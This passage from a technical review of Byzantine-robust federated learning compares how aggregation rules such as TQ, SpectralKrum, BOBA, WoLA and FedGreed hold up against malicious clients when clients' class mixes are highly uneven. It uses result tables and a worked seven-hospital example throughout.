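As an alternative, they proposed a truncated-quadratic rule, TQ, which ignores any update outside the radius. They compared it with clipping and other rules on the partly sorted MNIST data, where six of the 20 clients were attackers. The first five rows each give the lowest accuracy across six attacks, and the last row gives clipping's accuracy under the mimic attack alone. None of these runs used bucketing or mixing.

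| Rule | 3.1 effective classes (ρ = 0.5) | 2.4 effective classes (ρ = 0.6) | 1.8 effective classes (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQ | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 33.6% | 10.3% |
| Krum | 50.3% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Clipping (Huber) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Clipping (Huber), mimic attack only | 96.3% | 96.1% | 95.7% |

Clipping was among the best rules against mimic and "a little is enough", where the attackers' updates are no larger than honest ones. It failed when attackers reversed their gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues reported favourable results for clipping, but they had 20% attackers instead of 30% and chose the radius differently, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. An operator can't assume from good results against mimic that clipping is safe.

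TQ's results are impressive at ρ = 0.7, where clients are about as restricted as at alpha 0.1, but every client still has some images of every digit. TQ sets its radius partly from the median absolute deviation of each entry, which is the median distance of the clients' values from their median. In the seven-hospital example, this deviation is zero for all three entries because most hospitals send a zero for each disease. The radius then depends entirely on how far the server's starting guess is from the median, and a server that started from the median would reject every hospital. Clients that lack most classes completely could therefore be a much harder test for TQ than the clients in this experiment.

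### Comparing updates in fewer dimensions

SpectralKrum, which Tripathi and colleagues published in December 2025, tries to find directions in which honest updates agree. The server stores the combined updates from the last 50 rounds and uses principal component analysis to find the subspace in which they mostly lie. It projects the clients' new updates into this subspace and uses Krum's scores to choose n − f − 2 of them. It then discards any chosen update whose component outside the subspace is unusually long and averages the rest.

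Past results are harder to manipulate than current updates, and Bao and He's simplex suggests that a few dimensions are enough to represent class differences. But if earlier rounds left out a rare class, the subspace may lack the direction needed to represent updates from clients holding that class, and the length test could then reject those clients.

Tripathi and colleagues tested nine rules on CIFAR-10 at alpha 0.1, sampling ten of 100 clients each round. The results below are for two attackers and are averaged over all training rounds, so they are lower than final accuracies. In the adaptive attack, the attackers estimate the subspace and fit their updates to it.

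| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Reversed gradients | Adaptive attack | Server time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 39.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 1,312 ms |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 8 ms |
| DnC | 51.6% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 167 ms |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 39.6% | 76 ms |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 55.8% | 49.1% | 45.2% | 406 ms |
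| Krum | 26.8% | 27.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 7 ms |

SpectralKrum improved greatly on Krum, but so did Multi-Krum, which averages several updates without any projection. Multi-Krum beat SpectralKrum in six of the study's seven settings and practically matched it in the seventh, and it took less than a hundredth of the time. SpectralKrum's gain over Krum may therefore come from averaging more clients' updates.

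Tripathi and colleagues report that their method didn't help against flipped labels, backdoors, or attackers who stay within the normal variation of honest updates. The updates from these attacks lie largely within the honest subspace, so the length test can't detect them. SpectralKrum scored 44.5% without an attack, lower than under reversed gradients, which suggests that chance or unstable training affected the results by several points.

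The default subspace has 50 dimensions, but the 50 stored updates can't span that many once they are centred and the longest and shortest are removed. According to the paper, the server should then fall back on the coordinate-wise median. The reported results differ from the median's, so the code must handle this case in some other way, which the paper doesn't describe.

### What the server has to know

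Mixing, GAS, TQ and SpectralKrum all need a value for f. Bucketing needs it indirectly, because groups larger than n/(2f) can give attackers a majority. Centred clipping, as Karimireddy and colleagues use it, needs a radius instead. The radius is no easier to choose, because the right value depends on the spread of the honest updates and changes during training.

How much harm a wrong f does depends on the method and the attack. Liu and colleagues ran GAS with 20% attackers using "a little is enough", and had the server remove either 10% or 30% of the clients. For five of the six base rules, removing too few clients did less harm than removing too many. With Multi-Krum, accuracy was 55.7% when the server removed the correct number, 54.3% when it removed too few and 50.5% when it removed too many. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for the trimmed mean, where declaring too few attackers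 was disastrous, but their attackers sent random noise, which does far more damage than "a little is enough" when it gets through.

Wang and colleagues suggest always declaring the largest number of attackers a rule can withstand, which is just under half of the clients. TQ's accuracy hardly changed when they did this, whereas Krum and the trimmed mean sometimes did badly. In their theory, however, TQ's error bound still grows with each attacker declared beyond the true number.

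Results from different papers are hard to combine because the papers use different data splits, attacks and training methods. *ByzFL* (2025), an open software framework, lets researchers test different aggregation rules and preparatory steps under the same simulated data split and attack, with either FedAvg or single-gradient training. Comparing mixing, GAS, clipping and TQ on clients with one or two classes, and reporting recall for each class, would be more informative than reporting another average accuracy at alpha 0.5.

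## Repairs that use class labels or data held by the server

The breakdown point applies only to servers with no outside knowledge of the data. In a classification task, the server usually knows how many classes there are, and it may have some correctly labelled examples. It can check whether any mix of classes could have produced an unusual update, or whether an update improves the model on trusted data. With good enough data, a server can withstand an attack even when most clients are attackers.

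### BOBA: finding the subspace of honest updates

BOBA, the method of Bao and He, builds on their finding that honest updates lie near a simplex with one corner per class. For c classes, this simplex lies in a flat subspace of c − 1 dimensions, which is a plane if there are three classes. In its first stage, BOBA looks for that subspace:

1. The server computes one gradient per class from its own labelled examples and takes the subspace through these gradients as a first guess.
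2. It measures how far each client's update is from the subspace and sets aside the f farthest.
3. It fits a new subspace to the other n − f updates by truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the c − 1 directions that reproduce a set of points most closely.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the result stops changing.
5. It moves every update, including those it set aside, to the nearest point in the subspace.

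Without step 2, one very large vector could tilt the subspace towards itself. Setting updates aside affects only how the subspace is fitted, so an honest client among the f farthest can still contribute to the average.

In the earlier attack on Krum, an attacker copied the seven hospitals' average in the first three entries and put an error h in the fourth. The hospitals' updates lie exactly in a plane, and the attacker's update is a distance h from it. With f = 1, BOBA fits the plane to the seven hospitals' updates and moves the attacker's update into it, which removes h and leaves only an extra copy of the correct average.

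The fit can fail if there are too few honest clients. Bao and He require any n − 2f honest clients to be enough to reconstruct the simplex. Reconstruction takes at least c clients, so n must be at least c + 2f. With 20 clients and ten classes, this condition allows at most five attackers, and with 50 clients and 100 classes, it can't be met even for f = 0.

### Estimating each client's class mix

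An attacker can still send a harmful vector within the subspace. In the hospital example, (−4, 2.5, 2.5) lies in the plane, but no hospital could have produced it, because its share of pneumonia cases would have to be −400%. BOBA's second stage rejects such updates.

The server moves its class gradients into the subspace and uses them as estimates of the simplex's corners. For each client, it then finds the class shares for which the weighted sum of the corners equals the client's update. With ten classes, the update has nine coordinates in the subspace, which give nine equations for the ten unknown shares. The requirement that the shares add up to one gives the tenth.

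Noise can make an honest client's estimated share of a missing class slightly negative, so Bao and He reject a client only if one of its estimated shares is below −0.5. If this leaves fewer than n − f clients, the server keeps the n − f clients whose lowest estimated shares are highest. The server then averages the updates from the clients it kept.

A threshold of −0.5 still lets attackers shift the average a lot. With ten classes, an attacker can claim weights of −0.5 for nine classes and 5.5 for the tenth, which add up to one. If 15 of 115 clients do this and the honest data are balanced, the weight of the tenth class in the average rises from 10% to 80%. If they instead copied an honest client that holds only this class, the weight would rise to only 22%. The attackers would have to estimate the class gradients, but they could do so from their own labelled data, as the server does.

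A threshold of −0.1 would limit the weight to 33% but might reject some honest clients. In a test on CIFAR-10, Bao and He found that a threshold that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict, which usually reduces accuracy only slightly. They therefore recommend erring on the strict side.

### BOBA's results under attack

Bao and He used the same two-shard federations as in their tests without attackers. They added 15 attackers to the 100 honest clients on each image dataset, and 54 attackers to the 160 honest clients on AG-News. The attackers sent large random vectors, a reversed and enlarged copy of the honest average, or the "a little is enough" update. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across the three attacks, averaged over ten runs.

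| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA | 90.5% | 68.2% | 87.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 89.2% | 54.8% | 77.0% |
| Geometric median | 78.0% | 42.0% | 76.2% |
| Krum with bucketing | 73.6% | 36.5% | 73.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 42.4% | 7.7% | 55.2% |
| Plain average | 9.8% | 10.0% | 25.0% |

Under attack, BOBA's accuracy was at most 2 points below that of plain averaging without attackers. Multi-Krum came second on all three datasets, but its worst results on CIFAR-10 and AG-News had standard deviations of 16 and 19 points, so it did much better in some runs than in others. BOBA's worst results varied by 0.6 points or less.

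These federations were close to the limit of BOBA's guarantee, since about 19 honest clients held each digit and the server had declared 16 attackers. But none of the attacks was designed against BOBA or exploited the loose threshold, so BOBA would probably do worse than the table shows against an attacker who knows the method.

Without attackers, BOBA's accuracy was within 0.6 points of plain averaging's. Its maximum recall drop was 4.5 points on MNIST, 2.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on AG-News. The geometric median was almost as good on this measure but lost far more accuracy under attack.

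### What each stage and the server's data contribute

Bao and He tested the stages separately on Spambase, a set of emails labelled as spam or not. The experiment had 12 honest clients, most with only one class, and three attackers. The server had 30 examples of each class.

| Version | No attackers | Random vectors | Reversed average | "A little is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA | 93.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
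| Subspace from server data only | 84.6% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| No rejection by class mix | 93.4% | 57.5% | 39.4% | 93.4% |
| Training on server data only | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Plain average | 93.6% | 83.3% | 60.6% | 93.5% |

When the server skips the fitting and uses the subspace from its own 60 emails, the model is hardly better than one trained on those emails alone. Moving the clients' updates into this subspace discards most of what their data could add.

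Against the reversed average, BOBA without the rejection step reached 39.4% accuracy and plain averaging reached 60.6%, but this difference means little. The two accuracies add up to 100% and did not vary between runs, so one model almost certainly labelled every email as spam and the other labelled every email as not spam.

The repeated fitting may stop at a subspace that isn't the best one. To see whether this matters, Bao and He tried every possible choice of clients to set aside, which takes 455 decompositions per round when three of 15 clients are attackers. The accuracy was within 0.3 points of BOBA's, and BOBA needed fewer than three decompositions on average.

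In the main experiments, the server held 20 examples per class for each image dataset (200 images) and 30 per class for the news dataset (120 articles). Training on these examples alone gave an accuracy of 82.4% on MNIST, 81.2% on AG-News and 23.4% on CIFAR-10, so they were too few to replace the clients' data. The CIFAR-10 test suggests that five examples per class may be enough for BOBA, but one may be too few.

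Bao and He tested on MNIST whether BOBA's advantage comes only from having server data, which most of the other rules lack. They blended the other rules' results with the average of the server's class gradients. Some rules improved, but no blend beat the best of the original rules.

### WoLA: giving every client the same class mix

WoLA (worker label alignment), the method of Erbani and colleagues, changes how clients train, so that honest updates differ less in the first place. The clients share a target mix of classes, and each client weights its examples to match that mix. If D_y is the share of class y in a client's data and q_y is the target share, the client minimises

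(1/n) · Σ (q_y / D_y) · loss(x, y)

where the sum runs over the client's n examples. Suppose a hospital has 90% pneumonia and 10% heart disease, and the target is half of each. Each pneumonia X-ray then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each heart X-ray a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Both diseases now contribute equally to the hospital's gradient, as they do at every other hospital that uses the target.

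Erbani and colleagues prove that under label skew, all honest gradients converge to the same value as data grows. An attacker could then no longer hide among the differences caused by class mix. If the target class mix matches the overall one, plain averaging would approach this same gradient.

The proof requires every client to have examples of every class. If classes are missing, the gradients no longer align. Erbani and colleagues consider missing classes unproblematic because the weight for a missing class never appears in the sum, but this only shows that the formula still works. If a client holds two equally common classes out of ten and the target is uniform, all its examples get the same weight, 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Its update shrinks to a fifth of its length but keeps its direction. When every client is restricted in this way, WoLA does not make honest clients' updates more alike.

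WoLA can even bias the average when classes are missing. In the seven-hospital example, the overall class mix is 3:2:2. With that mix as the target, each pneumonia hospital multiplies its update by 3/7 and each other hospital by 2/7. This counts pneumonia's frequency twice, because more hospitals hold that class and each of them also gets a larger multiplier. Its weight in the average rises from 43% to 53%. A uniform target would avoid this bias here, but it would not reduce the disagreement between hospitals.

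Classes with very few examples also make the gradient depend heavily on which examples are drawn. If a class makes up 1% of a client's data and 10% of the target, each of its examples counts ten times, and a batch of 128 contains only about one of them. Erbani and colleagues found that larger batches consistently improved WoLA on FMNIST but had a less regular effect on CIFAR-10.

### How well WoLA works

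Erbani and colleagues tested WoLA with 17 clients, two to eight of them attackers. They combined it with four aggregation rules (Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians) and, in some runs, nearest-neighbour mixing. The five attacks included mimic and "a little is enough". The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at alpha 0.3, the most skewed setting. Each figure is the accuracy under the worst attack, averaged over the four rules and the whole training run, so final accuracies may be higher.

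| Repair | 2 attackers | 4 attackers | 6 attackers | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 17.7% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| Mixing | 45.7% | 17.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| WoLA | 57.0% | 46.9% | 28.4% | 11.9% |
| WoLA and mixing | 59.2% | 49.7% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| WoLA and mixing, class mixes misreported | 58.7% | 45.6% | 28.8% | 13.8% |

WoLA helped much more than mixing here, and the two worked best together. With four attackers, the combination scored almost 32 points more than mixing alone. On MNIST at alpha 0.3 with two attackers, WoLA reduced the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean from 4.46 to 0.07. Part of this reduction may have come from the model training better, since gradients shrink as the loss falls.

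The gains were smaller or absent when there were few attackers. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records with 100 classes, WoLA averaged 63.2% accuracy over all attacks at alpha 0.3 with two attackers, compared with 69.6% for mixing alone. WoLA was also slightly less accurate than ordinary training on this dataset when nobody attacked. The lower accuracy may be because, with so many classes, clients are more likely to have few or no examples of some classes.

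At alpha 0.3, clients often have at least a few examples of their rarer classes, which WoLA can use to align the updates. The experiments therefore show that WoLA works well on uneven data, but they don't include clients with no examples of most classes, where the formula predicts little benefit.

### What clients reveal about their labels

WoLA needs no server data, but the clients must agree on a target mix. Erbani and colleagues suggest three sources:

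- The server may already know roughly how common each class is, for example from national health statistics.
- The clients may report their own class shares, from which the server computes the overall mix.
- The clients may agree on a target for other reasons, such as equal weight for every class or extra weight for rare diseases.

Only the second option requires clients to report their class shares. A hospital's shares could reveal that it treats a rare disease or how many of its patients have a particular diagnosis. Attackers can also misreport their shares. In the last row of the table, each attacker claims to hold only the class that is rarest among the honest clients, which shifts a plain average of the reports as far as possible. The server limits the damage by taking the geometric median of the reports. The false reports lower the score by half a point with two attackers and by about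 8 points with six or eight.

The geometric median of the clients' reports can distort the target even if every client is honest. With the seven hospitals, it would give pneumonia 65% instead of 43%, as it did with their updates. Erbani and colleagues suggest protecting the reports with secure aggregation, but the server would then see only their sum and couldn't take a geometric median. An agreed target avoids both problems. In the three image datasets, a target with equal class weights would have been close to the true mix because the classes are about equally common.

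With BOBA, clients don't report their class shares, but the server estimates them for every client in every round. The updates already contain this information, so BOBA doesn't create a new leak, but a federation that wants to keep class shares private would have to accept that the server computes them.

### Choosing clients by their loss on server data

A server with labelled examples can also test each update by applying it to the model and measuring the loss. In 2020, Fang and colleagues proposed rejecting clients based on this test. Bao and He tested two versions, using the same small sets of server data as for BOBA. One version keeps the n − f clients whose own updated models have the lowest loss, and the other keeps the n − f clients whose updates most reduce the loss of the averaged model.

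Both versions got worse at parts of the task even when nobody attacked. The maximum recall drop was 25 points on MNIST and 20 on AG-News for the first version, and 27 and 22 for the second. They were vulnerable to different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the reversed average cut the first version's accuracy to 23.3%, and large random vectors cut the second's to 10.0%. The second version may fail because removing one enormous vector hardly improves the average while 14 others remain.

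The recall losses arise because a client with few classes can score badly on balanced data even if its update helps the average. In the earlier example of local training, a bias-only model trained by a client with two of ten classes gave those classes a combined probability of 94%, leaving less than 1% for each of the others. Its average cross-entropy loss on a balanced test set is about 4.0, compared with 2.3 for the untrained model, so the server would classify the client's update as harmful.

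But if five such clients hold different pairs of classes, their average gives equal probability to all ten classes. Its loss is 2.3, the lowest possible for a model with only biases, and removing any of the five clients would raise it.

### FedGreed: adding clients while the average improves

FedGreed, the method of Kritharakis and colleagues, reduces this problem by testing averages as well as single clients. The server sorts the clients' models by their loss on its own data, starts with the one with the lowest loss, then adds the next model to the average and measures the loss again. If the loss falls, the server keeps the new average and continues; otherwise it stops and uses the previous one. FedGreed doesn't require the number of attackers as an input.

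With no attackers and alpha at 0.1, FedGreed's accuracy was within 0.3 points of plain averaging's on CIFAR-10, FMNIST and MNIST. Clients that score badly alone can evidently still contribute when averaged with others.

The next table shows accuracy on FMNIST with three attackers among ten clients. The attackers either reversed the order of the labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on) or added random noise to their trained models.

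| Rule | False labels, alpha 1 | False labels, alpha 0.1 | Noise, alpha 1 | Noise, alpha 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGreed | 87.3% | 77.8% | 87.7% | 19.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 73.3% | 59.8% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 82.3% | 73.0% | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.3% | 75.5% | 48.2% | 43.7% |
| Plain average | 81.5% | 63.6% | 28.9% | 17.2% |

FedGreed was the best rule in three of the four columns and nearly the worst in the last. It failed in the same way on CIFAR-10 against noise at alpha 0.1, where its accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 23.8% for Multi-Krum. On MNIST, FedGreed still reached 95.5%. Multi-Krum had the advantage of being given the exact number of attackers.

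Kritharakis and colleagues explain that FedGreed is guaranteed only to do at least as well on the server's data as the best single honest client. When every client has very few classes, even the best one may make little progress by this measure, and a noisy model may score just as well. In the bias example, an attacker could return the server's model unchanged and get a lower loss than every honest client. FedGreed would start with the unchanged model and stop there if adding one honest model raised the loss. Repeating this every round could halt training, although the paper doesn't test such an attack.

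With milder skew, FedGreed can train a useful model even when most clients are attackers, which no rule without trusted data can guarantee. When eight of the ten clients falsified their labels on CIFAR-10 at alpha 1, it reached 52.5% accuracy, and none of the other rules exceeded 10%. The limit of one half on the share of attackers doesn't apply because the server can use its own data to tell honest clients from attackers.

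To provide that protection, the server tested models on half of the standard test set. For CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images, as many as the average client had for training, whereas BOBA used 200. A server with 5,000 balanced images could train a useful model itself. The paper doesn't report how good that model would be, so it's unclear how much the federation adds when most clients attack.

### Testing clients on their own examples

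The server can test each client's model on the classes that client holds, instead of testing every model on the same balanced data. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Credibility Assessment on Non-IID Data* (Zhai, Ren and colleagues, 2021), every client gives the server some of its examples before training. In each round, the server measures the loss of each client's model on that client's examples. It combines this loss with an anomaly score from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal model weights and reproduces unusual ones poorly.

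The server uses the combined scores as weights and rejects every client that scores below the average. It then trains the merged model a little further on the examples from the accepted clients. Zhai and colleagues report that the method resists attacks better than conventional rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using data splits in which some clients hold only one class.

This method no longer penalizes a flu hospital for knowing nothing about pneumonia, but it rejects honest clients even when nobody attacks, because some clients always score below the average unless all scores are equal. Hospitals with difficult diseases have higher losses on their own examples and are more likely to be rejected, as happened with the filter based on self-reported accuracy, which excluded most honest clients.

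Attackers also choose the examples used to test their own models. If a client labels pneumonia as flu in both its training data and the examples it shares, its model will do well on the test, and only the anomaly score can expose it. Finally, sharing raw examples gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. The other methods can use public or purchased data instead, if suitable data exist.

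### Costs and requirements compared

| Method | Labelled data at the server | What the server learns about clients' labels | Needs f |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA | 20 to 30 examples per class | Estimated class mix of each client | Yes |
| WoLA | None | Class shares, unless the target is fixed in another way | Only if the aggregation rule does |
| FedGreed | 5,000 images in the experiments | Nothing beyond the updates and their losses | No |
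| Zhai and colleagues | Examples from every client | Some of the clients' actual data | No |

WoLA adds almost no computation. BOBA's decompositions need computation proportional to the number of classes times the number of clients, while mixing compares every pair of clients. BOBA therefore scales better than mixing to many clients but worse to many classes. With ten clients, FedGreed tests the model up to 19 times per round, each time on all the server's data.

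For BOBA, setting f too high is usually safer than setting it too low. On AG-News, Bao and He found that declaring too few attackers ruined the model, while declaring too many did little harm until f became extreme, such as 100 with 160 clients. The trimmed mean, by contrast, loses accuracy with each extra declared attacker when the data are skewed. BOBA sets updates aside only while fitting the subspace, so a high f doesn't force it to exclude that many clients from the average.

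### Missing classes and classes that look different

All these methods can fail if the server's information about the classes is incomplete. Suppose the server has no flu X-rays. BOBA then lacks one corner of the simplex and can't estimate what share of each hospital's X-rays show flu. FedGreed can't measure progress on flu, so it may leave out the only flu hospital because its update makes the model slightly worse at other diseases. It also can't detect an attack that damages only the model's ability to recognise flu. If WoLA's target omits flu, WoLA gives flu X-rays a weight of zero, so the model never trains on them.

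A server can have examples of every class that look different from the clients' examples. If its X-rays come from one type of scanner, FedGreed will tend to select updates from hospitals with the same type. BOBA's subspace may omit the differences between scanners, so projecting updates onto it would remove information about some hospitals' images. WoLA equalises the weight of each disease, but it can't align the gradients of pneumonia images that look different.

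BOBA could instead use the hidden categories mentioned earlier, but ten diseases and three scanners would make 30 categories. At 20 examples per category, the server would need 600 examples, and every round would need at least 30 + 2f clients. The experiments with BOBA, WoLA and FedGreed all divided ordinary datasets by label alone, so they don't show how much accuracy these methods lose when the same class looks different from client to client.
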